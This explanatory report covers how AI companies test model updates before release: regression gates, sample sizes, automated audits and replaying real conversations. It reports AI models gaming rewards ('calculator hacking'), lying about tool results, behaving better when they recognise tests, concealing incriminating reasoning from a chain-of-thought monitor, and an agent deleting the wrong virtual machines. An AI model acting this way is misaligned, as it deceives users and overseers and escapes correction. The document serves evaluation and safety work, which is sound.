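In the example, the behavior limit triggers a full evaluation at the twelfth update, when the harm rate has reached 1.27 times its starting level. A limit of 5% per update would never have triggered one. If the same drift continued, the company would need four full evaluations in the year, which one team could manage at four weeks each. To reliably detect a rise in the harm rate from 1% to 1.25%, the company would need about 28,000 test conversations from each version, or far fewer if it chose prompts on which the reference version fails more often.

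Under this rule, a company can't avoid a full evaluation by splitting a change into smaller updates, because their effects are counted together. The rule also works for models that keep learning while they serve users, a possibility that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes as merging training with deployment. Such a model has no separate updates to compare, but the company can still compare the model's current state with a stored earlier version.

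However, the reference can drift. If the company accepts the higher harm rate after each full evaluation and makes that version the new reference, the rate can rise by 27% four times over four evaluations, reaching 2.6 times its original level by week 48. The company therefore also needs an absolute ceiling for each kind of harm, one that does not change when the reference does.

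## Building a test suite that fits inside the release window

A regression gate compares each update with the live version, to show whether the update made anything worse, and with the last fully evaluated version, to catch slow drift. If updates ship weekly, the gate may have one night to run. The company decides in advance which items (prompts or tasks, each with a rule for marking the result) the gate contains, how often to run them, and how large a drop in score blocks a release.

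### Choosing the items

A test suite can start with past failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite of core workflows and previously observed failures, which runs whenever the model version, a prompt template or the underlying document collection changes. The suite checks for broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal or a leak of sensitive data, and doesn't require new replies to match the old ones word for word. After an incident, staff can write several variants of the prompt that caused it, confirm that the faulty version fails them and the repaired one passes, and add them to the suite.

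Incidents cover only faults that somebody noticed, so the suite also needs items on known weak points, scored in groups. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single warning sign, such as the model's confidence, that predicted across all the tasks studied which items an update would break. One item is too noisy to block a release and an overall average hides too much, so *CASPER* (2026) judges regressions by "slices", groups of related items on which a model should do uniformly well or uniformly badly. In a small manual check of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database and login functions stayed stable across versions while tasks involving structured data drifted.

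The gate should also run its items under every setting available to users. For *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford trained a small open model on 6,000 medical answers, 75% of them subtly harmful. He then tested whether it would take more resources or autonomy than its task required. With reasoning switched on, it gave the safe answer about as often as a model trained only on correct advice (a gap of 1.2 points, within the noise). With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. A gate that ran only with reasoning on would have passed this model, and the fault would have appeared once somebody turned reasoning off to save money.

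A company should hide part of the suite from the people who train the model, so that they cannot tune it to the test. Hiding items also helps keep them out of training data. Anthropic gives this kind of leak as one reason evaluations become obsolete. The company might replace a quarter of the hidden items each month. This makes raw scores from different months hard to compare, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two versions of the model, because the gate runs both on the current items.

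### How many items a 3-point drop requires

Suppose the live version passes 70% of the items for some behavior, and the company wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real 3-point fall. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The test is one-sided because only a fall blocks the release. The 5% and 80% correspond to z-values of 1.645 and 0.842 on the standard normal curve.

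If both versions answer the same items, only the items on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores. With *d* for the share of such items and δ for the fall to be detected, the number of items required is approximately

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / δ²

If the versions disagree on 20% of items (an illustrative figure), *n* = 6.18 × 0.20 / 0.0009, or about 1,370 items. A 3-point fall would then mean that the new version fails about 158 items that the old one passed, and passes about 116 that the old one failed.

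If each version answers separate items, differences in difficulty between the two sets add noise. With *p* for the pass rate, the number of items per version is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

At a 70% pass rate, this comes to 6.18 × 0.42 / 0.0009, or about 2,890 replies per version. The company would need about 5,800 in all, compared with 2,740 for the paired test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the gain from pairing "free", because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

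An update can pass a small test suite simply because the suite has too few tests to detect a drop in safety. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only drops of 11 to 23 points. The gate should therefore report the largest drop its results can't rule out, as well as whether the update passed. A 3-point limit is also far too loose for severe harms, because a drop from 99% to 96% safe replies quadruples the number of unsafe ones.

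### Repeated runs and related items

Some of the disagreement between two versions comes from randomness in a model's replies. The company can measure this with a null test, which compares the live version with itself. When Kaplan did this with 180 questions, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points. Most of the noise in his comparisons came from the models and only 2% to 16% from the grader, so extra questions would have helped more than a better grader. The same model's scores also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is a good reason to run both versions on the same servers in the same session.

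Running each item several times averages out some of this noise. Miller splits the variance of a paired comparison into ω², from real differences between the versions that vary from item to item, and σ², from random variation in the two versions' answers. With *K* runs per item, *d* in the first formula becomes ω² + σ²/*K*. If a null test finds 15% disagreement, σ² is 0.15 and ω² is the remaining 0.05. Five runs per item bring the sum down to 0.08, so the gate needs only 550 items, but it collects 2,750 replies from each version instead of 1,370. Repeats are therefore worth paying for when items are scarce, as they are after an incident, but otherwise the money is better spent on new items.

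Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, to reduce noise. Doing so changes the behavior under test and can increase the variation between items. He also warns against counting related questions as independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence, so the test would need about nine times as many questions to be as precise as it appeared. Similarly, six rewordings of one jailbreak provide much less information than six different jailbreaks.

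### False alarms from many metrics

A company may track dozens of metrics, each a score for one kind of behavior. If 40 independent metrics each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update has a 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, chance of raising at least one, and raises two on average. A company that shipped a harmless update every week would see at least one false alarm in about 45 weeks of the year, and its staff would soon learn to dismiss alarms. Real metrics overlap, which makes the 87% somewhat lower, but the average stays at two. Testing against a second earlier version doubles that average to four.

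The table compares some remedies. Its figures are illustrative and assume 1,370 paired items per metric, with 20% disagreement.

| Rule for blocking an update | Chance of a false alarm per update | Chance of catching a 3-point drop in one metric |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 40 metrics fails at 5% | 87% | 80% |
| Any of 5 chosen metrics fails at 5% | 23% | 80% for those five, none for the other 35 |
| Any of 40 metrics fails at 0.125% | 5% | 30% |
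| A metric fails at 5%, then again on 1,370 new items | 10% | 64% |
| A metric fails at 5%, then again on 2,740 new items | 10% | 78% |

The stricter threshold is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of metrics. It controls false alarms best but misses 70% of real 3-point drops. To detect 80% of them again, the company would need about 3,320 items per metric. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, offers two less strict corrections. Holm's method gives the same overall protection against false alarms as Bonferroni's and misses slightly fewer real drops. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the metrics it flags, which suits metrics that prompt a review but don't block a release.

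The large confirmation run offers the best tradeoff. It misses two more real drops in a hundred than the first rule, and on a harmless update it adds about a tenth to the number of replies, because on average only two metrics need it. The company has to keep a reserve of unused items for every metric, because rerunning the original items would average out the randomness in the replies but not the randomness in which items were chosen for the suite. For the few most serious harms, a company may prefer to block the update at the first failure and accept more false alarms.

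### Finding the part that caused a change

When the gate blocks an update that combines several changes, engineers can look for the cause by ablation, which means removing one part at a time, rerunning the failed metric and checking whether the score recovers. Anthropic traced a fault in its April 2026 system prompt by removing lines this way. An update with six parts requires six extra versions, which at 1,370 items each is about 8,200 replies for one metric. If only one part is at fault, removing half the parts at a time is faster and can find the faulty part among eight in three rounds.

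This search can give misleading results when parts interact. If two new instructions each cause the same fault, removing just one leaves the fault in place. If they cause it only in combination, removing either one fixes it, so each looks like the sole cause. Adding each part on its own to the old version helps distinguish these cases.

Engineers can remove a prompt line, a tool or a filter in minutes, but removing a dataset from a post-training run means training the model again. A company that mixes several new datasets into one run is therefore much less likely to find the cause of a problem before the release date.

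### Testing fewer items

Testing two versions on 1,370 items for each of 40 metrics requires about 110,000 replies. If each reply takes 20 seconds and the company runs 100 at a time, the gate takes about six hours (illustrative figures), and a third version would add three more. Agent tasks can take an hour or more each, so researchers have looked for ways to reach the same result with fewer items.

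Many of the methods rely on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a model responds safely to an item as 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))), where θ is the model's overall safety, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. An item is most informative when *a* is high and the model responds safely about half the time. An adaptive test re-estimates θ after every reply and picks the most informative item left.

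Spagliardi and colleagues tried adaptive testing on six safety benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings of models with those from the full benchmarks. On five of the six, they reached a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order) with at least 80% fewer items. On AIR-Bench 2024, 6 of the 5,694 items were enough. But on HarmBench, a random sample did as well as the adaptive test. On SafetyBench, the adaptive test had not reached 0.90 after 3,000 items, while a random sample needed about 556.

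Savings on agent benchmarks are smaller but still useful. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that 15 tasks per benchmark cost an estimated 82% less to run and gave a rank correlation of 0.93 with the full results. Shi and colleagues instead stop each run early and predict whether the agent would have succeeded.

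A small subset of test items is more likely to rank a new model correctly when that model resembles earlier ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods of estimating a model's full benchmark score from at most 50 items, using 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled the old ones, applying a simple regression to a random sample cut the estimation error by 37% compared with averaging the sample. When the new models were better than the old ones, most methods were no more accurate than the average. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, try to avoid this problem by choosing items for the mental skills they require, without assuming that new models will fail where old ones did.

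For agents, a subset of tasks predicts rankings more reliably than it predicts full scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* also tested subsets on agents whose surrounding software had not been used to choose the tasks. The best subsets still ranked about 90% of pairs correctly, but they explained only 65% of the variation in full scores, down from 90% in the easiest test.

A high rank correlation can also hide errors in ranking similar models, and those errors matter most for a release gate. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, found that with only 10 items, no method could reliably rank two models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Telling similar models apart often took as many as 250 items, and at that size random sampling did about as well as the specialised methods.

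Even 250 items are too few for a release gate. Yauney and colleagues count a subset as reliable if it puts the better model first 80% of the time. A gate that used this standard would block any update that scored lower than the old version, including about half of all harmless updates. Holding false alarms to 5% while still catching 80% of real regressions of the same size takes about nine times as many items.

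Selecting items for ranking also removes some that a safety gate needs. Spagliardi and colleagues drop items on which all the models behaved alike, because they cannot help rank the models. But if every earlier version refused a request for help with a poison and the new one complies, that item is the most important result of that night's tests. A safety gate works better with a large random sample from each kind of behavior, plus a permanent set of items that no version should ever fail.

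### Automated audits

A fixed suite contains only the scenarios somebody has written, whereas automated auditing tools generate new ones. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, called a seed. An auditor model then plays the user, invents tools and their results, and talks with the model being tested over many turns. It can also go back and try a different approach. A judge model scores the conversation for deception, sycophancy and other behaviors. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a nonprofit took over its development in May 2026. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that generates many scenarios for one chosen behavior and measures how often it occurs.

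Anthropic says that testing an idea with Petri takes only minutes of a researcher's own time. It doesn't give a running time for a full audit, but the number of conversations can be used to estimate it roughly. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seeds once, for a total of 362 conversations per tested model. Assuming, for illustration, that each conversation has 20 one-minute turns and 50 conversations run at once, auditing both an old and a new version would take about five hours. Reading the worst transcripts, as Anthropic recommends, takes more time.

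Audit scores have known errors. In tests of whether models would report wrongdoing by their employer, some tried to do so when the "wrongdoing" was putting sugar in candy, which suggests that they were responding to a familiar story pattern rather than to actual wrongdoing. To make scenarios more realistic, Anthropic moved opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation and surrounded them with ordinary material, but some models then missed them. Their lower scores for acting without permission may not mean better behavior. Absolute scores also depend on which seeds the library contains, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

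Audits also give noisier comparisons between versions than a fixed suite does, because the auditor adapts to each reply and the two versions soon face different conversations. They can easily miss rare behaviors too. A behavior that occurs in 1 of every 500 conversations has a 48% chance of never appearing in 362 conversations. Audits are therefore better at finding new problems than at showing that there are none. When an audit finds a problem, staff can turn the transcript into a fixed item for the gate.

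### What a fast gate misses

Pre-release tests cannot catch a behavior that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI, for example, had no specific test for sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Audits reduce this problem, but people still choose which scenarios to start from and which qualities to score.

Gates also tend to miss faults that appear only in long interactions, because short items are cheaper to run and easier to mark. The Claude Code bug, for example, appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. According to Anthropic, human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by its own staff all missed it. A company can add a few long sessions to its gate, including some with idle periods, but it cannot run 1,370 of them overnight for every metric.

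Short chat tests can also be misleading about how a model behaves as an agent. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model further safety training on chat-style prompts. Afterwards, the model looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and adding test items or using stricter statistics will not correct for this. Audit conversations are still easy to tell from real ones. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code, which raised the rate at which its transcripts passed as real use from 4.6% to 32.8%.

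## Shadow deployment: running the new version on real inputs out of users' sight

In shadow deployment, a company can copy users' messages to the new version as they arrive, or record conversations and replay them later. Users see only the live version's replies, so a bad reply from the new version harms no reader. Real conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests because nobody wrote them as tests, and they also cover subjects that existing tests miss.

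### Copying live requests

*Shadow tests*, Amazon's documentation for a feature of its AWS cloud service, describes the usual way to run a shadow deployment on live traffic. The service sends a copy of each request to the hidden version in real time but returns only the live version's response. The customer can log or discard the hidden version's responses. AWS presents this mainly as a way to check speed and error rates before switching versions.

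Roblox, a games company, used shadow deployment to test a language model that interprets searches. According to *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026), the model ran on live traffic for a week, hidden from users. Half of its responses took less than 200 milliseconds, 99% took less than 400, and no request failed. Roblox did not learn whether the model improved searches until it later ran a four-day A/B test on users.

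Copying live traffic to the new version can also expose faults that depend on load. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends it for new weights, serving software and hardware, because real traffic includes combinations of prompt length and batch size that a fixed set of prompts does not. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which tested upgrades to software agents that control robots, isolated tests caught 60% of the regressions detected before activation, and shadow deployment caught the other 40%. Unstable retries, where an agent handles a failed action erratically, appeared only under live timing. The 60/40 split depends on the faults in that experiment, so it is weak evidence about chatbots.

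A language model's hidden replies are harder to judge than the output of ordinary software. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes Diffy, a tool that sends each request to both versions and reports any differences. If the responses are similar over a large and varied set of requests, Diffy's makers consider the versions equivalent. But a language model words its reply differently each time it runs, so a literal comparison would flag almost every reply, and the company needs graders instead.

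Copying every request to the new version roughly doubles the computing power needed to serve the model, while copying 1% adds about 1%. For a service with 100 million messages a day (an illustrative figure), copying 1% would still produce a million replies a day from the new version.

Tools are a more serious problem than cost. Google's guide to deployment and testing warns that a shadow copy of a shop's payment service could charge customers twice, and it recommends replacing outside systems with stubs that return prepared responses. An AI agent that can send email or delete files needs the same protection. However, stubs have no prepared responses for actions the live version never took, which are the actions testers most want to see.

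### Replaying recorded conversations

A company that replays recordings can run the same conversations through several versions, and run them again after a fix. It doesn't need a second system that keeps pace with live traffic. If each reply took 20 seconds and 100 ran at a time, 200,000 conversations would take about 11 hours. Grading the replies may cost more than generating them, since 20 categories with one grader each would require 4 million labels. However, a replay shows little about how the new version performs under real load.

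Recordings also give the company time to protect users' privacy. Before testing, it can leave out people who have not agreed to this use of their data and remove names and account details. With live copying, it has to do this as each message arrives, and the hidden version's servers become another place where private messages could leak. With either method, stricter privacy rules make the sample less representative.

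### The five steps of deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the best-documented replay method. They work at OpenAI, so this is a company's assessment of its own method, but they published their failures in detail. The method has five steps:

1. Evaluators draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the live model, Y. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest. If they draw the third of five user messages, this prefix contains three user messages and Y's first two replies.
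2. The candidate model, X, writes the next reply in an environment that resembles the real product as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. The evaluators add anything important to their list, fix the instructions for each grader and count the flagged replies. The share of replies flagged for a misbehavior is the forecast of its rate after release.
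5. After release, they run the same graders on X's real conversations. They check whether the audit missed a new kind of misbehavior, whether each known kind became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were.

Williams and colleagues estimate *r*(X), the rate of a misbehavior when model X is in use, by measuring *r*(X → Y), its rate when X continues conversations from model Y's deployment. They regenerate only one reply per conversation, because simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in early experiments.

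They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from the GPT-5.4 deployment and about 200,000 each from the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 deployments. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The graders covered 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were misaligned behavior, such as lying about a tool's results.

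The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main analysis uses the April forecasts.

### Predicting the direction of change

The most basic question for a release decision is whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They focused on misbehaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Among the disallowed-content categories that both methods covered, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%),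 compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Across all 20 categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of this size.

Three of the hard prompts' six errors were in one category, extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the set predicted no change each time, while the real rate rose or fell by a factor of 2.5 to 18. This is a weakness of a test set that models have learned to pass, but it also means the comparison rests on few independent cases. Without extremism, the scores would be 9 of 10 for simulation and 7 of 10 for the hard prompts. When smaller changes count too, the scores are 20 of 27 and 16 of 27.

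Simulation got only one large change wrong. Sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but both methods had predicted a fall.

### Predicting the rate

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues score a predicted rate by dividing the larger of the predicted and real rates by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. The median error across all the forecasts was also a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results.

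| Misbehavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled between models, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. A team that assumed the old rate would continue would have missed the increase.

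Overall, however, simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. It gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). The score for each category was

−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is now the forecast and *q* the share of real replies with the misbehavior. A lower score is better. An error on a common misbehavior costs far more under this rule than an equally large proportional error on a rare one. The poor forecast for fabricated facts cost simulation more than its entire deficit, so without that category it would have come out ahead. Nobody should drop a category after seeing the results, but the calculation shows how much the verdict depends on one grader and one behavior.

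The researchers converted hard-prompt results into rate forecasts using the past relationship between those results and real rates. Simulation beat these forecasts in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the results, so they say the comparison no longer counts as confirmatory. The original March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

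The no-change forecast did well partly because GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories. Simulation came closer to the real rate than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where that rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less. Most weekly updates probably change behavior less than a new named model does, so a company that simulates each update can expect the method to find occasional large changes but predict small ones poorly.

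Sample size also limits what shadow deployment can detect. With the regression gate's formula for separate samples, and the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, a company needs about 185,000 replies from each version to detect a harm rate doubling from 10 to 20 per 100,000. Detecting a rise from 10 to 12.5 takes about 2.2 million from each. A nightly replay of 200,000 conversations can therefore catch a doubling of a harm this rare, but is too small to enforce a limit of 1.25 times the reference rate.

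### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a misbehavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to do what training rewards instead of what its developers intended. Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have exposed the behavior before release. The old conversations did not need to contain examples of calculator hacking, because the new model produced them itself.

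This is encouraging but limited evidence that audits find new problems, because it concerns one fairly common behavior that the researchers already knew about when they ran the test. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies, and an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. They chose this threshold because a behavior at that rate would occur 20 times in the sample on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behavior that occurs at least ten times, which nobody has shown.

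Calculator hacking was also the method's worst failure. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast also got the direction of change wrong, implying that the problem had almost disappeared since GPT-5.2 when it had become three times as common. A team that relied on this number could have released the model believing that it had fixed the fault.

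### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations change after the release. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

*r*(5.4) / *r*(5.4 → 5.2) = [*r*(5.4) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4 → 5.2)]

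In the first ratio on the right, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so a gap comes from the environment. In the second, only the source of the conversations differs. The errors can partly cancel. As an illustration, if the environment halved the forecast but the new conversations produced only three-quarters as many failures as the old ones, the real rate would be 1.5 times the forecast.

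The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated the replies differently from the software behind ChatGPT, a problem they have since addressed.

Other companies can copy part of this check before a release by replaying the live version on its own conversations and comparing the resulting rate of unwanted behavior with the known real rate. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 in the GPT-5.6 system card and found that the estimates were off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. It then compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, so that shared errors would cancel. OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of about 40%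 in disallowed mental health responses.

Comparing two simulations can still miss a problem. If the simulated browser suppresses calculator hacking in both versions, both rates will be close to zero and the comparison will show no change. OpenAI found no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the method had missed the same behavior in GPT-5.4, which makes the result less reassuring.

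OpenAI also could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation since making them. A company that keeps improving its method can avoid this problem by saving each version of the simulation, including its graders, with the forecasts it produced, and then running those graders on real conversations after release.

### Changes within a single deployment

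A misbehavior's rate can change while the model keeps the same name. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied within each deployment with how much rates changed from one deployment to the next. In the median category, the variation within a deployment was larger. The change between deployments was larger only in the categories with the biggest changes.

Part of this variation probably comes from what people ask, which changes with the season and the news. But OpenAI also changed system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of users. Because rates vary between periods, comparing last week's rate for the old version with this week's rate for the new one can mislead. Replaying the same conversations through both versions removes the difference in traffic. Williams and colleagues also suggest using the most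 recent conversations, although their own forecasts drew on a longer period.

### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

To find out whether replayed conversations look like tests, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts from GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. The traditional tests mostly had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the copy mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

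The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because an outside reader may recognize a test that the model does not. Explicit reasoning that it was in an alignment test appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from two groups of such tests, but in 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about graders or oversight more generally, which OpenAI calls metagaming, appeared in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

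Later results with agents are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of tasks that the company's employees had given to Codex, its programming agent. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original transcripts. Those transcripts came from several models, so some of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than flaws in the simulation. The card also reports nearly identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated use. Still, a company should measure awareness for each new model and not assume that replaying real tasks removes it.

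### Simulating an agent's tools

A chatbot's reply often depends only on the conversation, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. By the time evaluators replay the task, those systems have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the candidate issues a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. They tested the approach on about 120,000 Codex transcripts from OpenAI employees, all with a full record of the code at the time, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

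- the original transcript, so that it can return the same result for the same command and reproduce failures such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated container where commands can run safely
- a searchable database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% when the simulator had all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, and a different judge may detect other flaws. The later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra used a newer judge, which picked the simulated continuation about 42% of the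 time.

There is also some evidence that the resulting forecasts are accurate. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions at severity level 3 than GPT-5.5. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of employees' real use then showed increases similar in size to those predicted. In one case, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted three others instead.

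The simulation predicted that Astra would misbehave less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the same 54,218 tasks, OpenAI counted 34 flags at severity 3 or above for Astra and 73 for Sol. The difference is too large to be chance, and it remained when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed signs of recognising a test. However, the monitor relies on the model's chain of thought to detect misbehavior, and OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the fall may therefore reflect misbehavior that was harder to detect.

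The simulator is likely to be least accurate where the new version behaves most differently from the old one, because the original transcript is less helpful when the new version issues different commands. For example, a new version that has learned another way around a security control would be acting in a part of the environment for which the simulator has the fewest records.

### Using public conversations instead

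Because outside evaluators cannot sample ChatGPT's private logs, Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their chats. The researchers used each of three GPT-5-series models to regenerate the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

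Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, show that this approach fails for six categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools, where errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat conversations did elicit calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real-world rate, so old conversations can expose a new fault if it doesn't depend on a new kind of task.

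With public data, anyone can test models from different companies on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. For the 11 models that also had published scores from the auditing tool Petri, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). The researchers do not know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about serious misalignment or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as invented facts. GPT-5.4 may also have favored other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

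### Reactions, new uses and missing traffic

A replay ends with the new version's reply, so it cannot show what the user would have done next. A slightly more flattering model might lead someone to confide in it more, return more often and ask for reassurance instead of advice. The relationship could become harmful even if each reply looked acceptable. This could explain the threefold underestimate for emotional reliance in GPT-5.4, but so could a flaw in the simulated environment.

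Companies can partly fill the gap with simulated users, models that play a person and respond to each reply. OpenAI runs such conversations for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and counts a violation in any reply, not only the last. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the results help compare versions but do not estimate how often violations occur in real use.

Recorded conversations also reflect what people wanted from the old version. Users stop asking for things that a model does badly or always refuses. When a new version can do them, people bring new tasks, some of them dangerous. A new tool creates the same problem, because no old conversation contains a request written for it. Williams and colleagues caution that their good results across the GPT-5 series do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

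A replay can also bypass the faulty part of a product. For example, a test that gave the model a complete stored conversation would not have run the code behind Claude Code's idle-session bug. Evaluators would have to replay the conversation, including its pauses, through the real session software to catch such a fault.

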